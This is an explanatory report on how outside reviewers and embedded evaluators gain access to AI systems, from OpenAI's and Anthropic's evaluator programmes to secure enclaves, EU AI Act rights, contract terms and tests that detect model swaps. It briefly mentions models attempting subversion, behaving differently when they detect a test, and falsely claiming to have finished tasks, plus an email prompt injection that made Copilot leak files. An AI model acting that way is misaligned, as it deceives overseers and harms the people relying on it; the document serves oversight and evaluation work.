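NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo Research may talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. This would probably deter an employee who wanted to report a problem without a manager's knowledge.

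### Comparing the terms with what evaluators asked for

Evaluators had already published their own conditions when OpenAI announced its agreements. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, has more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories work for organisations that now do embedded assessments, such as METR and Transluce. The letter sets five conditions:

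1. Evaluators are independent. They keep editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
2. The company hosts several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Redactions are limited in time and protect only critical interests, such as security and privacy. Evaluators can also speak to the company's board without going through its managers.
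4. The company does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding does not depend on its goodwill.
5. Evaluators get access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees who do comparable work, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

Anthropic's arrangement comes much closer to the fifth condition. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least learn where the gaps are.

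OpenAI did well on the second condition by choosing four organisations with different methods. In its October announcement, Anthropic gave employee-like access only to METR. It also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with others.

Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its project looks much like contract work for OpenAI, because the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Such work might well make models safer, but readers should not treat it as an independent audit.

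The third condition is harder for both companies to meet. Allowing redactions only to protect "critical interests" is much stricter than allowing them for any non-public information, which Anthropic could remove from METR's acceleration report and OpenAI can ask to have removed from Transluce's. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions directly to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, though Transluce's published terms don't mention two safeguards against retaliation, protection from lawsuits and guaranteed funding.

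Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) starts from the developer's safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify. The hospital's reviewer takes the same approach to the five claims about the hospital's assistant. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

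At OpenAI, the evaluators' task is to test four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Each claim needs different evidence. Training data can help test the first, but evaluators need logs of internal use to test the third.

By early December, Apollo Research and OpenAI disagreed about how much evidence Apollo would get. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo could reach a conclusion about that part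 of the training, but it could not support a claim about what OpenAI's models do in internal use. A contract that listed the evidence for each claim would have made this dispute less likely.

The length and timing of a visit also affect what evaluators can conclude. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends a continuous presence with detailed public reports at least every quarter, because developers change their models and monitoring so often that a single review soon goes out of date. The US nuclear regulator similarly stations at least two resident inspectors at every power plant. A company that can choose when to invite evaluators may pick a time when it expects a good result. A fixed schedule avoids this but gives the company time to prepare. Unannounced visits would show conditions closer to normal, but equipment and supervision are difficult to arrange at short notice.

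### Critics and the companies' replies

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators and its decision to invite them voluntarily. But he argues that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access, and that OpenAI seems to be retreating from that pledge. OpenAI said the programme fulfils its commitments under the White House Accord, in which AI companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that the announcement left out Altman's stronger promise.

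Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. She thinks interviews are important because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and request official statements about things they learn informally. This is a reasonable defence of starting small, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. But Transluce's own description confirms the critics' point that the current access is not employee-like.

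The companies also have a case for redaction. Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive. It therefore proposes showing the evidence to evaluators and letting them publish reasoned conclusions. It said its redactions from METR's acceleration report removed information that could speed up other AI developers. A safety report that let rivals copy Anthropic's methods might increase the risk it was assessing.

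Brinsa objects that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence. The objection is sound. Redaction may be justified, but it can still leave readers unable to check a conclusion. Letting a second evaluator see the full evidence and say whether it agrees would reduce this problem without publishing any secrets.

Critics have also questioned how much access alone can achieve. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this objection in its title and raises the question of how to ensure that such access produces useful results. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

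In the investigation at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research had transcripts, but first had to find out how OpenAI had selected them. If a company hands over 10,000 transcripts and none shows signs of deception, that supports a claim about all its agents only if the transcripts are a random sample or the complete set. Even an evaluator working in the company's office has to ask how many runs there were and who chose the transcripts.

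### What a customer gains from all this

Embedded evaluators can get several of the nine kinds of access that outsiders rarely get: traces, configuration documents, monitoring and incident records, and staff to question. They can also examine the live configuration instead of a copy. Other kinds of access depend on the agreement. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident could not query the model. Transluce can run its own tests on the models it receives, but its published terms don't include separate control of each safeguard. Evaluators have had from six days to several months, and every company has kept some power to redact.

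A customer gains much less when someone other than the model's developer assembled its system. If the hospital's assistant ran on an Anthropic model, METR's researchers could study how Anthropic trained and monitored that model, but they would not see the integrator's system prompt, record search, booking tool or output filter, or the nurse's screen.

The hospital can still use some findings. If evaluators reported that a model tended to claim it had finished tasks it had not, the reviewer could check whether the assistant ever announced bookings it had not made. Embedded evaluators could also find out whether a model vendor switches to a compressed model without notice. None of the four organisations at OpenAI has announced plans to investigate this.

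The method would be more useful to the hospital if its reviewer applied it to the integrator. In a few days at the integrator's office, the reviewer could read the search code, watch an engineer feed unsafe drafts into the filter, and ask to see the test records for the last model change.

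## Getting more access: vendors' objections, secure arrangements and legal rights

The hospital's reviewer wants to read the integrator's search code and feed unsafe drafts into its output filter. The integrator doesn't have to agree unless a contract or law requires it to, and it may have good reasons to hesitate. A reviewer who understands those reasons can propose an arrangement that addresses them.

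### The security risks of outside access

Hurel and colleagues sorted the security risks into seven categories, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts:

- **Model theft:** someone obtains a working copy of the model, either by copying its weights or by training an imitation on its answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have trained on its models' answers.
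- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about how a company trained its model to build a similar one. US prosecutors accuse a former Google employee of stealing details of the computing systems on which Google trains its models.
- **Model manipulation:** someone changes the model itself, for instance by planting a backdoor.
- **Safety bypass:** someone gets around the safeguards without changing the model. In 2025, researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a company's internal files.
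- **Accidental exposure:** someone releases sensitive material by mistake. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network.
- **Credential compromise:** an attacker steals a reviewer's password or digital key. In August 2025, attackers used keys stolen from a sales chatbot to copy large volumes of customer data from Salesforce.
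- **Access persistence:** an account stays open after the review has ended, and someone misuses it.

Only the LLaMA leak began with a company giving outside researchers a model. The other incidents show that such attacks happen, but not that reviewers often cause them. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the risks are hypothetical. Google, which has its own models to protect, supported their project.

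They also rated how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means the access helps meaningfully, and "low" means it helps only indirectly. A dash means they gave no rating.

| Kind of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Bypass | Exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
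| Queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
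| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, but they are useful in a negotiation because they show that "security" is a much better reason for refusing some requests than others. The hospital's reviewer mostly needs the configuration, test results and tools. Those three rows contain only two high ratings, for leaked test results and for access that stays open through a tool. Document storage rules would deal with much of the first risk, and accounts that expire automatically with much of the second. Letting an evaluator fine-tune a model would be far more dangerous than giving the hospital's reviewer this access.

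Query access is rated high for the risk of safety bypass, but a vendor that sells queries to the public already accepts that risk, and one more careful tester adds little to it.

The matrix covers closed frontier models and has no row for an integrator's source code. A small software firm may worry more about revealing its search code than OpenAI does about revealing a system prompt, because that code could be most of what the firm owns.

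Reviewers can also reduce these risks. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its answers. New staff practise responding to awkward questions, because even confirming that METR has no access to a model can reveal something. METR also restricts which programs can run on its computers and has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means an outside auditor examined the design of its security controls.

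A hospital could not easily copy all of this, but it could name the two or three people who will see the integrator's material, give them a separate laptop and agree on a date for deleting their notes.

### Other customers' privacy, staff time and legal exposure

An integrator that sells to several hospitals keeps records about all of their patients, so it should refuse to give one hospital's reviewer its complete logs. It can still provide that hospital's own records and a test copy of the system with invented patients.

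Some questions do concern other customers, such as how often the assistant books the wrong patient across all the hospitals that use it. Remote inspection can help answer them. The reviewer writes the analysis, the company runs it on data that never leaves its computers, and the reviewer gets only the approved result. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for this purpose, tried the approach with the French video platform Dailymotion in 2023. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes the trial as a proof of concept in which outside researchers studied the platform using private data on video impressions, which record when the platform showed a video to someone. However, researchers who cannot browse the raw records may miss a problem they did not think to ask about.

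Reviews also take up staff time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists vetting, laptops, supervised rooms and escorts, which occupy engineers, lawyers, managers and security staff. Charnock and colleagues add that a company may have nobody with the experience or the time to set up these safeguards. Both papers recommend appointing one person to coordinate the review. Standard contracts also help, because the two sides don't have to negotiate every term.

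At a small integrator, the coordinator may be the only engineer who understands the search code. Several hospitals could share one review of the common parts, so this engineer has to answer the same questions only once. Each hospital would still have to test its own permissions and nurses' work.

Legal exposure is harder to remove. A review produces documents that a court may order the company to hand over. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* gives the example of the US bank Capital One, which had to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. While reviews remain voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by refusing one.

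The reviewer can promise to tell the company about any legal demand for the records, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep them confidential. The company can also check a draft for factual errors and publish a reply. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* concludes that developers will have to accept much of the risk, because any review that provides real assurance might find something embarrassing.

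The same paper mentions exit clauses that let a developer withdraw before publication. The hospital should not accept a clause that stops its reviewer from reporting to the hospital's managers, who need the findings most when the results are bad.

### Reading rooms, managed devices and remote analysis

In a reading room, a reviewer can examine confidential material under supervision but cannot take it away. Lawyers in US patent cases use this arrangement for source code. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes the rules of the federal court for northern California, under which the other side's experts read the code on a secured computer in a lawyer's office. They take no copies, and every inspection is logged. European Central Bank inspectors similarly get a lockable room inside the bank they are inspecting and read-only access to its systems.

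A reading room would work well for checking the hospital's claim that the assistant never shows one patient's record to another patient. In a day or two, the reviewer could find the lines of code that restrict each search to the logged-in patient and ask an engineer about exceptions. The main drawback is that the reviewer leaves with only notes, which the company's lawyers may want to check. A reviewer who can read the code but not run it may also miss faults that appear only in use, so the hospital still needs end-to-end tests.

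A company-managed device is a laptop the vendor sets up and can monitor. It gives the reviewer more time with the material than a supervised room does, and the vendor can still block copying and cut off access immediately. But the vendor may be able to see which files the reviewer opens and work out what the reviewer suspects. The reviewer may also be unable to install independent analysis tools. It is sensible to agree in advance which tools the laptop will have, and to keep draft conclusions on a machine the vendor does not control.

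To let a reviewer check claims about the model's internals, a vendor can offer an interface that runs the reviewer's analysis without releasing the weights. For example, the reviewer might submit 500 messages and get back the model's activations. Charnock and colleagues recommend such interfaces because they allow some grey-box and white-box methods with less risk of theft.

The vendor has to build and maintain the interface, and some secrets can still leak through it. Charnock and colleagues note that researchers have used word probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design. The reviewer has to trust that the vendor ran the analysis on the right model, unless the vendor can prove which model answered.

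### How a secure enclave works

These arrangements protect the vendor's secrets, but an evaluator may have secrets too, such as test questions that must stay out of later models' training data. A secure enclave, which is a protected part of a computer, lets two parties combine their data without showing it to each other. In the classic example, two millionaires find out which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances.

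Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a vendor and an evaluator can use an enclave to run secret questions on a secret model:

1. One party rents a computer with enclave chips from a cloud company and starts it with software that both have agreed on. The party that rents it can switch it off but has no other special powers.
2. The computer calculates a hash of each layer of its software. A hash is a short code that acts as a fingerprint, because changing the software changes the code. The chip signs these hashes with a private key that depends on secret numbers built into it at the factory.
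3. Each party checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer. It then compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to. If they differ, it sends nothing.
4. The vendor uploads the model, and the evaluator uploads the questions, through encrypted connections that end inside the enclave. The chip encrypts everything in the computer's memory with a temporary key, so the cloud company cannot read it.
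5. Each party inspects the program that the other wants to run, and both approve the programs.
6. The enclave runs the questions through the model and releases only the agreed results, to one party or both. It then shuts down and destroys the temporary key.

Step five is the most awkward. The signature proves which software is running, but not that the software is harmless. The vendor's program could secretly send out the questions. The evaluator would want to read the program to check, but it may contain trade secrets.

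The solution Trask and colleagues propose relies on the fact that even a secret program consists of simple operations from public software libraries, such as adding two tables of numbers. The vendor can black out parts of its program, while a separate tool checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. None of these operations can send data out of the enclave, so the evaluator can accept the hidden code without reading it. An evaluator can hide parts of its own marking code in the same way.

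Enclaves still require some trust. The cloud company and the chip manufacturer could defeat the protection by working together, and so could anyone who obtained the chip's secret keys. A flaw in any layer of the software could also expose the data.

### What the enclave pilots achieved

OpenMined tested an enclave with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute in 2024. In place of their secrets, the two organisations used harmless stand-ins, GPT-2 (an old public model) and five rows from a biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent nearly all the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

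On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first test with real secrets in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. No model had ever processed the test questions, which came from the reserve set of a safety benchmark called AILuminate and covered dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers themselves. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

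OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that neither evaluator could see the model's weights and that Google could not see the questions or the answers. The technical paper gives no scores, so the pilot shows that the procedure worked, not how the model performed. The pilot also shows that a large vendor's lawyers, engineers and security staff will accept such an arrangement, which the 2024 test with stand-ins could not show.

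The protection was incomplete, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge. Some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite with public operations, and AVERI accepted that it could neither inspect this code nor confirm that it used only approved operations. Google also owned the cloud service and ran the checks on the enclave's signature. The arrangement protects an evaluator well against its questions accidentally entering training data, but much less well against deliberate cheating by Google, because the cloud company that is supposed to be neutral also owns the model.

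The pilot used a single graphics chip. The largest models need many connected chips, and the timing of messages between them could reveal information about the model. Enclaves slow the chips by less than 5%, so speed is less of a problem. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck, as they were in 2024. The US standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined on such evaluations and intends the results to inform voluntary standards.

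An enclave is a poor fit for the hospital's assistant. It protects data partly by restricting outside connections, but the assistant has to call a model vendor's interface and write to an appointment book. Someone would have to move all these parts into the enclave or set up secure connections to them. The hospital could more easily use an enclave to test a self-contained medical model. Trask and colleagues mention MedPerf, a platform that tests such models on patient data that never leaves the hospital holding it. An enclave only hides data during a test, so it would not give the reviewer access to the integrator's change records or incident reports.

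### Who has a legal right to access

If a vendor refuses every arrangement, the law may still compel it to grant access. In the EU, however, most of the strong access rights belong to certifiers and public authorities.

An amendment to the EU's AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for many "high-risk" systems, National Law Review reports. For listed uses, such as recruitment and credit assessment, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those sections include suppliers' duties to integrators.

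| Part of the AI Act | Who can use it | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53 and Annex XII: documents about a general-purpose model | Integrators | August 2025 |
| Article 25: help from suppliers | Integrators of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 13: instructions for use | Customers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Annex VII: data, tests and the model | Certifiers | In practice, when the high-risk duties apply |
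| Article 74: documents, data and source code | National authorities | In practice, when the high-risk duties apply |
| Article 92: evaluation of a general-purpose model | The EU's AI Office | August 2026 |

The descriptions below cover the articles as the EU adopted them in 2024, so a reviewer who plans to rely on one should also check the amended text.

Article 53 requires the vendor of a general-purpose model to give integrators enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. Annex XII lists the minimum this information must cover, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, number of parameters, maximum input size and, where applicable, the type and origin of its training data. The list does not include safety test results or advance notice of changes. The vendor can also protect its trade secrets, and a vendor of an open-source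 model is exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. These documents would help the hospital's integrator choose a model but would do little to support any of the hospital's five claims.

Article 25 is more useful. It requires a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the integrator, specifying the information, technical access and other help the integrator needs to comply with the Act. A model vendor could therefore have to explain an empty answer to the integrator if the integrator needs that explanation to meet its own duties. But the hospital cannot enforce the agreement because it is not a party to it.

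Article 13 gives the customer its own right to the integrator's instructions for use, but no right to verify them. The instructions must state the accuracy to which the integrator tested the system, known circumstances that could create risks, and how people should oversee it. Where relevant, they must also explain how to collect and interpret the logs.

Even that depends on whether the hospital's assistant counts as high-risk. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, and some medical software is high-risk because it is a medical device. An assistant sold only for booking appointments might fall into neither category. If the hospital then used it to decide which emergencies to treat first, the hospital could acquire a provider's legal duties. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) warns that this can happen to customers who repurpose a system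 for a high-risk use.

Certifiers have stronger rights, which Annex VII grants in stages. A certifier first examines the technical documents and, where necessary for its work, gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It can then demand more evidence or tests, and must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. It can ask for the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable methods have failed, and must give its reasons. Many systems never reach a certifier, because the Act lets providers assess their own products for most of the listed high-risk uses.

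Under Article 74, national authorities can similarly get the documents and data for a high-risk system. They can also see its source code if they need it to check compliance and if testing based on the documents and data has proved insufficient. The authorities must keep trade secrets confidential, so a customer may never learn what they saw. The hospital can still file a complaint asking the authority to examine the system.

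Article 92 lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluate a general-purpose model to check the vendor's compliance when the documents it requested do not settle the question, or to investigate a systemic risk. The office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. If a vendor refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mills reports that the 2026 amendment kept 2 August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendment expanded the office's enforcement role.

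Independent evaluators depend mostly on the Code of Practice for access, and vendors sign it voluntarily. Signatories promise to have qualified outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, and to give those evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", as quoted by Hurel and colleagues. The Code exempts models that are similarly safe to one already assessed, and vendors that looked for qualified evaluators but found none. It doesn't entitle any particular evaluator to access, because the vendor chooses whom to appoint.

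In the US, Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes. The law requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year for an independent audit. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the law that also requires developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which is narrower than checking whether their models are safe. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to send the state's emergency office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Neither requirement gives a customer's reviewer access.

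### Contract terms to ask for before buying

The hospital therefore has to get most of its access through its contract with the integrator. It has the most bargaining power before it signs, when the integrator still wants the sale. Its requests should be specific, because a general promise of "reasonable cooperation" lets the integrator decide what is reasonable.

Each term below supplies something that the hospital's reviewer lacks. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

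| What is missing | Term to ask for |
|---|---|
| A safe way to make 3,000 test bookings | A faithful copy of the live system, with a working booking tool and invented patients, for four weeks before launch and again after major changes; a rate limit high enough to finish the test |
| The search code and permissions | Two days in a supervised reading room with an engineer present; another visit whenever the search changes |
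| Separate tests of the filter and the nurse | The ability to insert clinicians' unsafe drafts before the filter in the test copy, and a record of the filter's decision on each |
| Traces | Logs of searches, tool calls and filter decisions for the hospital's own patients, kept for at least 90 days, with an identifier that the model vendor also records |
| Evidence that the integrator tests model changes | Dated test results before each change goes live; 14 days' notice of planned changes; any notice from the model vendor passed on the same day |
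| Permission for hostile tests | Written consent from the integrator, which also obtains the model vendor's consent; a test account separate from the live service |
| Incident records | Prompt notice of any failure at another customer that could also affect this hospital, without patients' or customers' names |
| Freedom to report | The right to share findings with the hospital's board, regulators and other hospitals, after the integrator has had ten working days to correct errors and identify trade secrets |

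In return, the hospital can offer terms that answer the integrator's objections. Hurel and colleagues recommend several that bind the reviewer, such as destroying data after the review, reporting any security breach and ending access on a fixed date. The hospital could also agree to pay for the engineer's time beyond a set number of days, so both sides would know what a longer review would cost.

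The integrator cannot promise 14 days' notice of every change if the model vendor's terms allow unannounced ones, so the hospital should ask to see the relevant terms between the two companies. It can then ask the integrator to use a fixed model version, if the vendor sells one, and to run a small set of test messages every day, which might reveal unannounced changes.

The contract also needs a consequence for refusing access, such as the hospital's right to suspend the assistant without paying for the time it is off. Otherwise, if the vendor refuses access to the reading room after launch, the hospital's only remedy could be a lawsuit.

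If the integrator will agree to only two of these terms, the hospital should choose the test copy and the search code. Wrong bookings and leaked records can harm patients before anyone at the hospital notices, and the hospital has no good way to check for either in advance using only its own records.

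## Checking that the system tested is the system in use

Suppose the integrator agrees to both terms, and the reviewer makes 3,000 test bookings on the copy and finds no errors. The hospital can apply that result to its patients' bookings only if the copy and the live system behave alike, and only until something changes.

### Four ways the two can differ

The model vendor may change the model or how the model runs. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money that customers would struggle to notice. The provider could send requests to a smaller model at busy times, quantize the model (store its numbers less precisely), drop the early part of a long conversation or reuse an old answer to a similar question. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checked 31 commercial services that ran Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave measurably different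 answers from the models Meta had published. At the time, only two of the nine companies behind those services disclosed any optimisation that would alter answers.

The integrator may change the configuration, as Anthropic did when it told Claude Code to be less wordy.

The copy may have differed from the live system from the start. This can be unintentional. If the integrator fills the test appointment book with invented patients who all have different surnames, the reviewer will miss the mix-ups they are looking for. A dishonest integrator could also run the copy on a better model than the live system uses.

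Finally, even if the copy is exact, the model may behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. For example, records for forty patients all named "Test Patient" and born on 1 January would strongly indicate a test.

### Checks that need only queries

The simplest check is to ask for a fixed model version and record the version name that comes back with each answer. This catches changes the vendor labels, but not new weights under an old name, which some providers have served, or changes to the software that runs the model.

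The reviewer can also send the same prompts again later. But a language model picks its words partly at random, so two different answers to one prompt prove nothing. The reviewer has to compare many answers with many answers, which is what Gao and colleagues' test does:

1. The tester chooses a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 short extracts from Wikipedia, in five languages, and asked the model to continue each one.
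2. The tester collects ten answers to each prompt from a trusted reference and ten from the service under test. The reference can be the published model, or the same service at an earlier date.
3. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word).
4. The tester averages these counts for pairs within the reference, for pairs within the service, and for mixed pairs. The distance is the first average plus the second, minus twice the third. Statisticians call it the maximum mean discrepancy.
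5. The tester shuffles all the answers into two random groups and recalculates the distance, many times over. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the two sources differ.

For example, if answers match at 20 positions on average in all three kinds of pair, the distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 20) = 0. If the mixed pairs match at only 15, the distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 15) = 10, and the shuffles show whether chance could explain a distance that large.

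With 250 answers from each side, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across quantized models and models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made). It was weak at distinguishing 32-bit from 16-bit numbers, but this matters little because Gao and colleagues accepted both when they audited real services.

Services often return plain text instead of tokens, and swaps are harder to detect when the test compares characters. The test still detected every swap between unrelated models. Swaps within the Llama family were harder to detect, with a detection rate of 75% when the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 replaced the 70-billion one. Each audit of a commercial service cost less than a dollar.

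### What later work found about the test

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reported much worse results. For smaller models that a provider had quantized, the test's detection rate stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, which is what chance would produce for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The reviewer therefore shouldn't assume the 77.4% applies to another model.

A provider that substitutes only some answers is even harder to catch. The test measures a squared distance, so if one request in ten goes to a cheaper model, the measured value is a hundredth of what a full swap would produce.

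A test can also raise a false alarm when an honest provider changes its software. The same 2025 study measured large distances between copies of one model running on different software, including at Together AI, whose services had all passed Gao and colleagues' audit.

*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses both problems by treating the many legitimate ways of serving a model as equally acceptable. It met its target for false alarms on all 26 ordinary, legitimate services in its trial, and a few hundred requests were enough to detect substitution of 10% of answers. The requests cost cents, but the tester also has to score the answers on local graphics chips. *DiFR* (2025) describes another test, which compares each answer with about 100 from a copy of the model on the tester's own computer. A customer can't do that with a closed model, because the vendor keeps its weights secret.

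For frequent monitoring, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for prompts on which two next words are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model can alter which one it picks. The method needs only the output text, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the next best method of its kind. *KBF* (2026) describes a method suited to agents, in which the tester offers the model several equivalent tools and compares how often it calls each one.

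### A weekly check at the hospital

During the review, the hospital's reviewer writes 200 messages from invented patients and saves many of the assistant's drafts for each. Every week afterwards, the hospital picks 25 of these messages at random and sends each one ten times to the live system from a test account, whose drafts don't reach the nurses' screens. It sends them at different times across days, nights and weekends, in case the vendor switches models at busy times. Choosing the messages at random makes it harder for anyone to recognise them and treat them specially.

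The hospital then compares the 250 new drafts with drafts saved from the original review. If it compared them with last week's drafts instead, small changes could each pass the weekly check and still add up to a different system.

If Gao and colleagues' figures carried over, which may be optimistic, a swap to a smaller model from the same family would have a 75% chance of raising an alarm in a given week. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the hospital would also get 2.6 false alarms a year. If each took six hours of staff time to investigate, the total would be about 16 hours a year. But if the hospital suspended the assistant for a day after each alarm, its clerks would have to make 200 bookings by hand.

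An easy remedy is to repeat the test the same day with different saved drafts and act only if both tests raise the alarm. This reduces false alarms to about one every eight years. It also lowers the chance of detecting the swap in any one week to 56%, but the chance of detecting it within three weeks is 92%. These figures assume that the tests are independent, so the hospital should use different drafts each time.

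The hospital can't determine from the test whether the new drafts are worse. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the distance and the difference in accuracy on programming tasks. The reviewer should therefore also count something that matters to patients, such as how often the assistant tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. Suppose it did so in 90% of drafts during the review. The table shows how many drafts the hospital needs, both from the review and from the new test, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that rate.

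| The share falls from 90% to | Drafts on each side, with 5% false alarms | Drafts on each side, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60 | 90 |
| 80% | 200 | 300 |
| 85% | 690 | 1,000 |
| 88% | 3,800 | 5,700 |

If all 250 weekly drafts answered messages about chest pain, the hospital would probably notice a fall to 80% but not a fall to 88%. To detect the smaller fall, it would have to pool about four months of drafts.

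An alarm from the live system also doesn't show who changed what. To look for the cause, the hospital can send a separate set of prompts directly to the model vendor's API each week. If those answers stay the same while the assistant's drafts change, the integrator's part of the system is the likelier cause. This isn't conclusive, because the vendor may serve the hospital's account and the integrator's differently.

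The reviewer can use the same method to test the copy. Before spending four weeks on it, the reviewer sends identical messages to the copy and the live system and compares the drafts.

### Signed records and hardware attestation

With the integrator's help, the hospital no longer has to guess the system's configuration from its outputs. The integrator's software can record the configuration whenever any part of it changes, listing the model version, the permissions, the filter threshold, and hashes of the system prompt and search code. The integrator digitally signs each record and attaches the current record's number to every trace. The reviewer can then check whether a booking on 3 March ran under the configuration that the hospital tested.

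Song objects that the party signing the receipt is the one whose cheating the customer wants to detect. That is right, but the hospital worries mostly about forgotten or unannounced changes, not fraud. A signed record makes those changes easy to catch, and a false record would at least be evidence in a dispute.

Hardware attestation requires less trust in the company. As in a secure enclave, the chip signs a hash of the software it has loaded, which can include the model's weights. Tinfoil (2026), which sells this service, presents it as proof that a provider has not quietly quantized a model or shortened its context. According to a later Tinfoil post, Nvidia's version adds about 5–7% overhead to ordinary use, but the overhead reached 33–38% when researchers attached tools for inspecting the internals of a 744-billion-parameter model.

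As with an enclave, the customer still has to trust the chip maker. Song adds that attestation ties the vendor to particular chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. A vendor that serves a model on several kinds of chip could therefore attest only some of its answers.

### Cryptographic proof of which model answered

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a short code that binds the vendor to one exact set of weights. With each answer, the vendor then provides a proof that running those weights on the prompt produces that answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or rerunning the model.

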